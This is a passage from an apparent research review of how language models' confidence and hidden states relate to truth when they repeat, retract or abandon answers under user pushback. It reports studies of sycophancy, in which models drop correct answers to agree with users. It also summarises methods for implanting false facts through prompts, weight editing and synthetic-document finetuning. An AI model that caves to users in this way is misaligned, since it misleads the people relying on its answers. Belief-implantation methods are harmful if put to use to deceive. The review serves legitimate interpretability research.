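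The neutral condition is the most relevant to reaffirmation because it resembles a user asking again without giving a reason. In that condition, the model kept every visible answer and became more confident in it, with no new grounds for doing so. The first-turn probability is therefore a better guide to how well supported a claim is than the higher probability when the model repeats it. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. However, all these models had to reply with only a choice, and the advice was presented as coming from a model rather than from an objecting user.

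### Scoring answers outside the conversation

When a model changes its answer, the conversation can make a new wrong answer look well supported. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three open models questions, replied with persuasive messages, and measured confidence with length-normalized sequence likelihood. For Llama-3.1-8B, the calibration error (ECE) rose by 10 to 20 percentage points between the first and second answers, depending on the question set. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where the likelihood rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

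When a model changes its answer after the user pushes back, the probabilities before and after belong to different answers. A model might start with "Canberra" at 0.7 and end with "Sydney" at 0.8. The second probability depends on everything the user and the model have said, so it does not mean that the model's training supports Sydney more strongly than Canberra.

Zhang and colleagues also scored later answers with only the original question as context. The next table compares the calibration errors, in percent, apparently all for the trivia set TriviaQA:

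| Model | First answer | Second answer, whole conversation | Second answer, question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 26.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 10.2 | 15.5 | 10.3 |

When scored without the conversation, the second answers were about as well calibrated as the first, so most of the added overconfidence came from the context. The wrong answers that Llama adopted under persuasion presumably got low probabilities again once the persuasion was removed. This comparison works well for adopted errors. For a reaffirmed error, it only recovers the first-turn score, so it won't help if the model was confidently wrong at the start.

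P(True) also became less well calibrated. On Qwen2.5-7B, its calibration error rose from 31.4% to 38.3%. This is compatible with Tran's result for the same model, which was about how well P(True) ranks answers rather than how well it is calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, MTCal, trains a small neural network on the model's hidden states to predict how often answers are right at each turn. It reduced the error for Llama's second answers to 2.3%. A developer could use such a score to warn users about unreliable replies. But the score can't establish what the model represents, because the network has learned from labelled examples how often answers are right after persuasion.

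Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, propose another measure, P(Sufficient), which is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the information so far is enough to make its answer the only correct one. They compute it, like P(True), from the logits of two option letters. Suppose the model has to guess a city and its only clues are that the city is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. It may guess Bogor and be right, but other cities also fit. P(Sufficient) measures the model's confidence that the clues rule out those other cities, rather than its confidence that Bogor is correct, which is P(True).

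In this city game, P(Sufficient) responded more to the clues than P(True) did. On Llama-3.1-8B, its rank correlation with the number of clues was 0.69, against 0.20 for P(True), and its average gap from accuracy was 35 points, which is still large, against 67. In a similar game of twenty questions, P(Sufficient) rose with the clues no more reliably than P(True), and measuring how often repeated samples agreed gave a much smaller gap (18 points against 41).

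Zhang and colleagues also replaced some clues with filler exchanges that add no information, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes". A good measure should not rise after filler, and they report that P(Sufficient) distinguished real clues from filler better than the other measures did. "Are you sure?" also adds no facts, so the same test would be useful for reaffirmed claims, but their dialogues contain no challenges. P(Sufficient) would also need a different interpretation for the question about the capital of Australia, because that question determines the answer from the start and only the model's knowledge may be missing.

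### How much the model may write before answering again

Most of these experiments ask for a short second answer, which gives the model little chance to find new reasons. Lee varied how much the model could write before its second answer. Lee read the first answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D after "The answer is (". The user then asked "Are you sure?", and the model replied freely up to a token limit. Lee then added "Final answer: (" and read the letter probabilities again. This avoids a common grading error, in which a program searching the reply picks up an option that the model only mentioned.

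On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, pushback lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.3 points with a 96-token limit, which is within the margin of error. With a 1,024-token limit, it raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 2.6 points at the lower limit and rose by 3.8 at the higher one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B changed 3.6% of its right answers at both limits, but its correction rate rose from 21.3% at the lower limit to 49.6% at the higher one.

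The rates of caving and correction also show how strongly a reaffirmation indicates that an answer is right. Qwen3-4B initially answered about 66% of the MMLU questions correctly. Among the questions it got right both times or wrong both times, 67% were right with short replies and 75% with long ones. Accuracy could be a little higher among answers the model actually repeated, since it may have switched from one wrong letter to another on some questions. Still, when the model had little room to think, reaffirming its answer gave a user almost no information beyond its first-turn accuracy. With more room, a reaffirmation was moderately informative.

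Lee gives a rule for when a challenge improves accuracy overall. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and k the share of right answers it gives up. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive when a is below the break-even accuracy a* = c/(c + k). For OLMo-2 7B on ARC-Challenge, c was 36.8% and k was 12.8%, so a* = 0.368/(0.368 + 0.128), or 74.2%. Its first-turn accuracy was 76.6%, slightly above this, and pushback cost it 1.2 points (with an interval that includes zero). Qwen3-4B was more accurate on the same set, at 85.9%, yet it gained 3.9 points because it caved so rarely that its break-even accuracy was 93.2%.

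The rule follows from arithmetic and would hold for any model. It shows that we can't judge from a caving rate alone whether a model responds badly to challenges. A model that gives up many right answers may still become more accurate when questioned if it started with many wrong answers and corrects enough of them.

The models sometimes abandoned right answers even when their first-turn confidence was high. Of the right answers to which it had initially given a probability of at least 90%, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% after the challenge, and OLMo-2 abandoned 12.8%. Uncertainty about the original answer can't easily explain these cases, although Lee used the raw probabilities, which may overstate how reliable such answers are.

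When challenged, OLMo-2 typically opened its reply with "You're right" or an apology and then kept its correct answer. Lee's text and table both give a figure of 80% for MMLU but seem to count these concessions differently. On either count, they were very common. A researcher who classified replies by their first sentence would record most of them as caving. The Qwen models almost never conceded in words while keeping their answer, so verbal agreement and changes of answer need to be measured separately for at least some models.

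Lee also tried to reduce caving by steering. Using questions the model had first answered correctly, Lee averaged its hidden states after the challenge in cases where it then kept its answer, subtracted the average for cases where it caved, and added the resulting vector to the model's hidden states. In Qwen3-4B, adding the vector at high strength at layer 18 made the model less likely to change its answers but no better at judging which ones to keep. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but correction of wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy did not change.

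In Qwen3-8B the learned vector had little effect, and in OLMo-2 it did no better than a random one. Lee then applied steering only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B, whereas a perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9 and 1.5 points, respectively. Steering could therefore have been useful in Qwen3-4B with better signals of correctness. Lee ran most of these tests without letting the model reason before its second answer, so they don't show that selective steering would fail with longer replies.

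### What stated confidence adds

Users of most commercial chatbots cannot inspect token probabilities, but they can ask the model how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what this reported confidence predicts. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of a later choice. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

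Kumaran calculated how well each confidence score predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness, both as AUROCs, and took the difference. Across two question sets and four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, verbalized confidence on a labelled scale predicted the decision better than correctness, by a median of 0.13. The median difference for calibrated token probabilities was 0.02. The token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the labelled scale.

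This difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. A model might have a noisy estimate that its answer is right and withhold the answer whenever the estimate falls below 0.5. The estimate would then predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbalized confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (0.49). If it had been further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both. The argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence, which is plausible for models that answer with a single letter.

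It is less plausible for reasoning models, whose uncertainty may be spread over a long chain of thought. In these models, verbalized confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven available comparisons. It still predicted the later decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 tests.

Kumaran found a similar split inside Gemma 4 31B. Probes on hidden states from just after the answer predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Steering along a direction specific to verbalized confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer, so the connection is at least partly causal.

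No user objected to the answers in these experiments, but deciding to stand by a displayed answer is close to reaffirming it. The results suggest caution when a model repeats a claim and says it is very confident, because its stated confidence may predict whether it will keep the claim better than whether the claim is true. Tran's results partly conflict with this, since Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones after the user pushed a false answer.

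Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the same separation in hidden states. They asked models each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict how often the answer would be right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

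Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy that is not reflected in its stated confidence. The accuracy probe supports the claim that the model has this information. The near-right angle between the two probe directions is weaker evidence that stated confidence does not reflect it, because most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and two probes can still give correlated scores if the hidden states vary along both directions together. The probes also came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating. However, steering moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics questions between 23% and 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the added vector. The questions stayed the same, so stated confidence is a poor measure of the evidence.

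*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between stated confidence and output probabilities across 30 open models and eight classification tasks, with an average correlation of 0.135 on individual questions. One reason is that models use little of the confidence scale. A model that says "9 out of 10" almost every time cannot express small differences in its probabilities. Stated confidence was also less well calibrated in models trained to follow instructions (average error 0.287) than in base models (0.191).

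A low correlation between stated confidence and token probability therefore doesn't mean that a model is hiding its doubts. The two scores can also agree without being right. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, they agreed unusually well, but the models' accuracy was low. Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to treat token probabilities as the true uncertainty, which seems right given how much the conversation can change them. When a model repeats a claim with a high token probability but low stated confidence, two imperfect measurements conflict, and we can't assume that either one is the model's real view.

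Another disadvantage of stated confidence is that asking for it during an argument may change the outcome. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, studied longer exchanges, with up to four rounds of persuasion against claims the models initially got right. After each round they asked a separate yes-or-no question, read the answer from the probability of its first token, and left the question and answer out of the conversation so they could not influence later rounds. This let them detect a change of position even when the model's reply had politely rejected the persuasion.

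On general yes-or-no questions, four rounds of challenges misled GPT-4o-mini in 16% of cases and Llama 3.2 3B in about 96%, usually in the first round. Making the models report their confidence led them to give up their positions sooner, although Huang and colleagues had expected that it might help them resist. A researcher who asks "How confident are you?" after every challenge may therefore be adding to the pressure whose effects the question was meant to measure.

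## Experiments that change the internal state and observe the reply

A probe score can predict a model's reply even if the internal state it measures does not affect that reply. For example, questions about obscure people might both lower the score and make the model more likely to retract its answer. A probe can also detect information in a hidden state that later layers never use. To find out whether the state affects the reply, researchers have to change the state while keeping the text the same.

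Researchers change a model's internal state in two main ways. Steering adds a vector v to a hidden state h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the push. If v points from wrong answers towards correct ones, a positive α makes the state more like those that follow correct answers. Lee tried steering on models' tendency to cave when challenged. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another, as Marks and Tegmark did with statements about Chicago and Toronto.

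Steering isolates a single direction, but it can push a state to values that never occur in ordinary use. The result may then show what researchers can make a model do rather than why the model behaves as it does. Patching avoids this problem because the model produced both states itself, but it copies the whole state, including anything unrelated to truth.

### Errors the model could have recognized

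Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, used these methods to study retraction. They needed errors that a model could recognize, so they asked questions with two conditions, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". One answer was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. In separate conversations, they asked the same model where she was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions conflicted with the original question's conditions. A second set of questions asked for the children of lesser-known parents, for example "Name a child of Joe Jackson". For comparison, they collected correct answers that passed the same checks, taking some from the answer key because the models produced too few.

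They then showed the model each question followed by the answer, as if the model had just written it, and let it continue. No user objected or asked for a check, so every retraction was spontaneous. The table gives each model's retraction recall, the share of wrong answers it took back.

| Model | Birthplace questions | Parent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
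| OLMo-2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The models did not retract most of their errors, although they had the facts needed to reject them. The retractions they did make were usually correct, since between 77% and 99% of the retracted answers were wrong. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did better on the birthplace questions, retracting 53% of its errors.

The rates depend heavily on wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, recall on the birthplace questions rose to 46% when the question began "Can you name" and fell to 6% when it ended "Just name one". In the original format, the model ended its sentence or its reply directly after the name in 74% of cases. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so the sentence had to continue, recall rose from 26% to 57%. The same change made no difference on the parent questions. Some errors therefore went uncorrected because the model stopped before writing anything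 that might reveal them. This fits Lee's finding that models correct more of their wrong answers when they can write more.

### What the hidden state registered

When a model doesn't correct an error it could recognize, its hidden state may represent the answer as wrong even though the reply doesn't indicate this, or the hidden state may not represent the answer as wrong at all.

To decide between them, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 answers to trivia and science questions from three unrelated sets. Half the answers were correct, and GPT-4-turbo had written the wrong ones. They trained a separate probe for each layer, using the hidden state just after the answer. None of the training data involved retraction. They then applied the probes to the birthplace and parent questions.

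The probes were poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would take back, especially from the middle layers on. The model tended to retract answers with low scores and let those with high scores stand. This pattern appeared in all three models and, somewhat more weakly, in the 70B model.

Ordinary uncertainty doesn't explain this. For Llama-3.1-8B on the birthplace questions, two measures of uncertainty predicted retraction little better than guessing. The average entropy of the answer's tokens (how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens) had an AUROC of 0.518, and disagreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.533.

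Yang and Jia call what the probe reads the model's momentary belief and distinguish it from the model's stored knowledge, which the separate questions test. In the Clinton example, the model's weights may allow it to answer "Chicago" when asked where Clinton was born. But to reject her as an answer to the original question, the model has to retrieve her birthplace, compare it with New York, and have the result available when it continues its sentence. The separate question makes this much easier because it specifies which fact to retrieve.

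This answers the central question, at least for this kind of error. When the models stood by their wrong answers, their internal states mostly did not mark those answers as wrong at that moment, even though the models had the knowledge needed to do so. The idea of a model that secretly "knows better" describes these errors poorly, and they belong with the honest mistakes in the four-way table of replies and readings.

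The conclusion assumes that the probes would have detected such a signal if it had been there. They were trained on wrong answers that another model had written to a different kind of question, and a signal that a politician comes from the wrong city might lie along another direction. The poor results on correctness therefore count against only one direction. Still, the probes didn't simply fail to transfer, because their scores predicted a behaviour they weren't trained to predict.

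The questions were also special in that checking an answer takes a second step, whereas a direct question, such as what the capital of Australia is, needs only one fact. A user's "Are you sure?" might itself lead the model to look up the birthplace. Yang and Jia did not test whether a high score after the first answer predicts that the model will reaffirm that answer when challenged.

### Steering towards retraction

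To test for a causal effect, Yang and Jia took the mass-mean direction (the average internal state for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones) from the three unrelated sets. They added or subtracted it only at the last token of the answer, and chose the layers and strength using ten extra wrong answers. Subtracting it, which moved the state towards "incorrect", made the models retract more than 70% of all answers. Adding it almost eliminated retraction. Because adding and subtracting had opposite effects, simple damage to the model's computation is very unlikely to explain the results.

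However, the 70% included correct answers. About half of the answers that Llama retracted under this steering were wrong, which is roughly the share of wrong answers in the test set. In the version with "is" after the name, it retracted 97% of its wrong answers and about the same share of its correct ones. The vector changed whether the model retracted an answer but did not improve its ability to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. Lee's steering was similarly limited because it changed caving and correction together.

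A less interesting explanation is that the vector simply makes words of denial more likely. Runs where the push was too strong give this some support, since Llama consistently wrote "nor" after the name and OLMo-2 often wrote "Nope" or "notwithstanding". At the chosen strengths, the replies look more like real checks. For example, after naming Giannina Braschi as a poet from Panama City, Llama wrote that she was not the answer and gave her birthplace as San Juan, Puerto Rico.

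The researchers also applied the vector to mathematics problems at the point where Llama had made a mistake in its working. Llama went on to reach the right answer in 20% of these cases. A few words of denial might be enough to make the model redo the step, though they could not supply the right number.

Yang and Jia then traced how steering affected the rest of the reply. In an attention head, weights set how much each earlier token contributes, and value vectors hold the content that it contributes. The researchers took either the weights or the values from a steered run and patched them into an unsteered run of Llama, again with "is" after the name. On the birthplace questions, the steered weights raised recall only from 57% to 59%, while the steered values raised it to 98%, as high as full steering. The values accounted for less of the effect on the parent questions, where recall was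 56%, compared with 82% for full steering. Steering towards "incorrect" did make the model attend more to its answer, but it mainly changed the content that the answer contributed to later tokens.

Finally, they finetuned Llama to write "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" after each name. Recall rose from 26% to 85% on new birthplace questions and from 15% to 90% on new parent questions. The old steering vector still worked on the finetuned model. Subtracting it made the model reject every wrong answer and nearly all the correct ones. The old probes, without refitting, also separated correct from wrong answers better than before.

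Yang and Jia take this to mean that finetuning gave the model more accurate internal beliefs. It shows at least that the model could learn to have the relevant knowledge available by the end of the name. But the finetuned model has to write its verdict immediately after the name, so the hidden state there must already help produce the words "is" or "is not the correct answer". The better probe scores might therefore reflect the words the model is about to write rather than a separate judgement that leads to them.

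### Whether the correct answer survives when the user is wrong

Research on sycophancy starts from the opposite case, in which the model answers correctly on its own but wrongly when a user suggests a different answer. The hidden states might still encode the correct answer when the model gives the wrong one, or the user's answer might replace it there too.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven open models multiple-choice questions together with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. The user's claimed expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. This behavior is close to caving but differs from it, because the opinion came with the question and the models had no earlier answer to give up.

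To follow the answer through the layers, the researchers used the logit lens. This method takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and applies the model's final output step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The result is a logit for each of the four options at every layer. For an option x, they computed

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit).

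If the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 1 and 3, then B scores 1 and D scores 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead in runs without the user's opinion, while the user's answer pulled ahead in runs with it. When the opinion was in the prompt, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, so the readings don't match the paper's title, which suggests that the model first reaches the truth and then overrides it.

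*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) supports this order of events. It also measured the four options' probabilities layer by layer, and found that the model encodes the user's opinion before it selects an answer. After layer 16, the correct answer's probability rose sharply when the prompt contained no opinion, but the user's answer rose instead when the prompt included the misleading opinion. The paper proposes that the opinion leaves a reference to the user's preferred option, which the model later uses to select its answer.

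Wang and colleagues describe two stages, the shift in preference around layer 19 and a larger divergence in the final layers. They measured the second by comparing logit-lens probabilities with and without the opinion. They call this divergence a deep change in representation, but a measure based on output probabilities could rise simply because the model is about to give a different answer.

Their patching worked in both directions. Copying a state from the plain run into the run with the opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. Copying a state from the opinion run into the plain run raised agreement there to 47%. But they patched Llama at layer 32, its last layer, even though the paper reports that the divergence peaks near layer 23. The last layer's output nearly determines the answer, so replacing it is close to replacing the answer. Patching at layers 16 to 19, where the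 preference first shifts, would have tested the mechanism better.

A frozen probe can help show whether pressure weakens a model's internal signal for the correct answer or replaces it with a signal for a wrong one. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) trains a probe on runs without pressure to predict which of four letters is correct, then applies it unchanged to runs under pressure. If pressure only weakens the signal, accuracy should fall towards 25%, the level of guessing. If a wrong answer replaces the correct one, accuracy should fall below 25% because the probe now points to the wrong letter. In the paper's worked example, the correct answer is D, but the final-layer probe predicts A with 81% confidence.

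A result like this would show displacement only along the direction that the probe reads. Such a probe may have learned to predict the letter the model is about to choose, since on easy questions that letter is usually correct. The probe could then stop detecting the correct answer while other parts of the model still carried evidence for it.

Pandey's work on attention heads is the main evidence that something of this kind survives. When Pandey silenced the shared heads that signal a wrong statement in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help the model resist false claims, and the model can lose that resistance while keeping its factual knowledge.

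Pandey concludes that when models agree with a falsehood, they register the error and agree anyway. The silencing experiment doesn't quite establish this. The large rise in agreement came from cases in which the model had previously resisted, so it shows that the signal was active and useful in those cases. It doesn't show whether the signal was equally present in the original 28% of cases, in which the model had agreed. The evidence for that has to come from the probe readings.

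Training also seems to reduce sycophancy without removing the signal. Sycophancy fell tenfold between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, but the shared heads remained. This suggests that the same information about an error can lead to different replies, depending on how training has connected it to the model's behaviour.

Pandey's findings conflict less with Yang and Jia's than they seem to, because the falsehoods in Pandey's study came from the user, and nothing prompted Yang and Jia's models to assess their own answers. A model could well detect a user's error but not its own.

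### Agreement that develops during reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the suggested answer can displace the model's own over the course of the text as well as across the layers. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, measured this in three open models using the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts. At each point they subtracted the logit of the option suggested in the prompt from the logit of the option the model had chosen without any suggestion. A positive difference means the model still leans towards its own choice.

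The suggestion made the final layer lean towards the suggested option before the first word of the reply. Asking for step-by-step reasoning weakened this lean from the start. During the reasoning, some runs moved further towards the suggestion, some moved away from it, and some that had begun with the model's own choice ended with the user's. The researchers sorted the runs by their final answers, so the end of each path had to match its group and the starting points are more informative. Runs in which reasoning corrected the answer had started out favouring the user's option, so an early reading in favour of the suggestion did not mean that the model had lost its own answer for good.

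The written reasoning rarely explained these recoveries. In most of them, the text neither mentioned the user's suggestion nor gave it extra attention. Someone reading only the text would have had little reason to think the model had changed its position.

Reasoning usually made the models less sycophantic. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B had first answered correctly, it adopted a user's wrong suggestion 38% of the time without reasoning and 8% of the time with reasoning. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 8% without reasoning to 17% with it.

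Feng and colleagues only took readings. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, also intervened, but on the written reasoning rather than the hidden states. In the test conversations, a user shared a personal worry and then asked a science question, suggesting a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that each model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. To measure the effect of a sentence in the reasoning, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points.

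In one example, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested tidal waves and sedimentation as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Then it wrote a sentence that used the family's history as a reason to prefer tidal waves. The log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the suggested answer's probability fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

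Here the user's answer clearly displaced the correct one, which had been ahead. Restarting from just before such a sentence often brought the correct answer back, so the model still had the knowledge. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found a related pattern in text alone, where the reasoning under sustained pressure contained both the correct option and the attacker's.

In the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic runs contained at least one such anchor. Only 13% of the correct runs contained a sentence that raised accuracy by the same amount. Duszenko concludes that agreement depends on a few decisive sentences, while correct reasoning is spread out. How the questions were selected probably explains some of the difference. On a question the model usually gets right, accuracy starts high, so it has to fall a long way in a run that ends wrong and can rise only a little in a run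 that ends right.

At the end of the prompt, probes on the hidden states identified runs heading for an anchor with 55% to 68% accuracy, depending on the model. At the anchor itself, accuracy was 73% to 78% (chance is 50%). The paper treats this as proof that the prompt does not settle the outcome. That seems right, but 68% is well above chance, and Feng and colleagues also found a lean before the reasoning began. The prompt seems to create a tendency that the reasoning then strengthens or reverses.

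Duszenko suggests that sycophancy leaves a trace because the model has to suppress its knowledge of the correct answer. The experiments don't test this, because the probes classified sentences by their effect on the final answer, not by whether the correct answer was still present. When the definition of an anchor included sentences with smaller effects, the probes for two of the four models also did no better than a classifier given only the words.

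### Caving on facts and caving on opinions

If caving displaces the truth inside the model, it should look different there when the question has no correct answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the two cases. In half of their conversations, the user made a false claim, the assistant corrected it, and the user pushed back. In the other half, the user stated a strong opinion, the assistant stayed neutral, and the user pushed back. GPT-5-mini wrote the assistant's first reply, and the model under study wrote the second.

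The researchers trained probes to separate replies that gave in from replies that held firm. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.91 on the kind of conversation they were trained on, but their scores on the other kind depended on the model. A probe trained on factual cases scored 0.91 on opinions in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on opinions scored 0.87 on factual cases in Gemma and 0.70 in Llama.

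The probes used the last token of the whole conversation, so they could have relied on words of agreement that the model had already written. Steering provides a check on this. In Gemma, vectors from factual and opinion conversations each changed the rate of giving in by 63 to 82 percentage points on both kinds of conversation. In Llama, the factual vector changed the rate of giving in on facts by 22 points, and the opinion vector changed it by 11. The opinion vector changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 59 points, and the factual vector changed it by 19.

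Baez and colleagues did not measure whether the correct answer survived, but their results bear on what a "caving direction" represents. In Gemma, nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.84) controls giving in about facts and about opinions, so it probably concerns agreement with the user more than truth. In Llama the two directions are almost unrelated (−0.11), so the one for facts could more plausibly include a part specific to facts. Pandey also found that the two kinds of agreement had perpendicular directions, although they used the same heads. A probe for caving may therefore provide little information about truth in one model and possibly more in another.

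### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Genadi and colleagues found that a direction that can be used to detect a property does not always control it, although these experiments often assume it does. They could detect caving in several parts of the model, including the hidden states, but steering worked best in a few attention heads in the middle layers. Those heads attended unusually strongly to the user's expressions of doubt.

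Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the problem systematically in three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a whole family of directions,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1.

Here Δμ is the mass-mean direction for true and false answers, the same kind of vector Yang and Jia used for steering. Σ describes how much hidden states vary among true answers and among false ones, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researchers choose.

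Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, Δμ is (1, 1), and the numbers vary independently within each group, with variances 4 and 1. With λ = 0, w is proportional to (0.25, 1). The second number gets more weight because it is less noisy and so separates the groups better. As λ grows, the noise matters less and the direction of w approaches that of (1, 1), the plain difference between the averages.

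The best direction for reading truth was never the best for changing it. Reading worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance within the groups, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across the models for both truth and a second property, the sentiment of reviews. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the plain difference. When the researchers adjusted each push so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, the best truth probe changed the model's preference for true answers over false ones only 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference.

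Adding αv to a hidden state changes the probe score w·h by α(w·v). For a push of a given length, the score rises most when v points along the probe's own direction, w, yet pushing in that direction had only a weak effect on the model's answers. A large change in a truth probe's score may therefore come with only a small change in what the model says.

Yang and Jia read their models' internal states with trained probes but steered the models with the difference between two groups' average states. Steering along that difference also moves the score of any probe that tells the groups apart, but the part of the difference that causes retraction may not be the part the probe detects. Their experiment therefore gives good evidence that the difference vector affects retraction, and only indirect evidence that the probe measures the cause. A vector's effect can also change during a conversation,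 so even a well-chosen direction may work differently after a challenge.

Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards saying they did not know. They sorted wrong answers by how often the model repeated them in five further attempts, leaving out questions where any attempt was correct. Among errors the model repeated at most twice, steering increased abstention by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Among errors it repeated at least four times, the increases were 5, 4 and 2 points.

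The second group is more relevant to reaffirmation, because a model that repeats an error in separate attempts would probably also repeat it to a user. The group's resistance to steering fits the view that many such errors carry little internal doubt for steering to amplify. It may also be that the steering vector, which came mostly from questions on which the models had abstained, doesn't capture the kind of doubt that would lead a model to withdraw a confident answer.

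## Tests on models whose beliefs were set by training or prompting

When a model picks up an error in ordinary training, researchers don't know what it learned about the subject, so they can't easily tell whether it has no doubt about the error or their methods missed the doubt. One way around this is to choose a false claim and make a model accept it. The researchers then know what they taught the model without relying on the probe, so they can check the probe's readings against it.

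The weakness of this design is that a model can learn to assert a claim without accepting it. A model that has learned to tell users that cakes bake at 450°F might still use 350°F when writing software for an oven. Researchers therefore need several tests of whether the model accepts the claim, and these sometimes give conflicting results.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They sorted the facts by how plausible the model would find them beforehand:

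| Kind of fact | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Science that contradicts it on inspection |
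| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that plainly contradicts it |

For each fact, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. They then tried three ways of getting the model to accept the fact.

For the first method, prompting, Anthropic's model Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The second method, editing, used AlphaEdit to change the model's weights directly so that it associated a subject with a new object, such as 450°F instead of 350°F as the best temperature for baking cakes. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

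Slocum and colleagues first checked whether the models used the implanted facts in tasks that didn't mention them. For the cake example, they asked the models to write code for a smart oven, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted and finetuned models mostly gave answers that fitted the false fact, though less often for egregious facts. Edited models did not, and editing often changed one statement about a subject without changing what followed from it.

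Plausibility strongly affected whether finetuning worked. On most of the tests, the probability that the unmodified model assigned to the false answer in a two-option question accounted for about 60% of the variation in success.

### Whether the fact survives a challenge

Prompted and finetuned models behaved alike until a test challenged the implanted fact. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model had to find what was false in a text that contained the implanted fact. In the third, a debate, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the fact was wrong.

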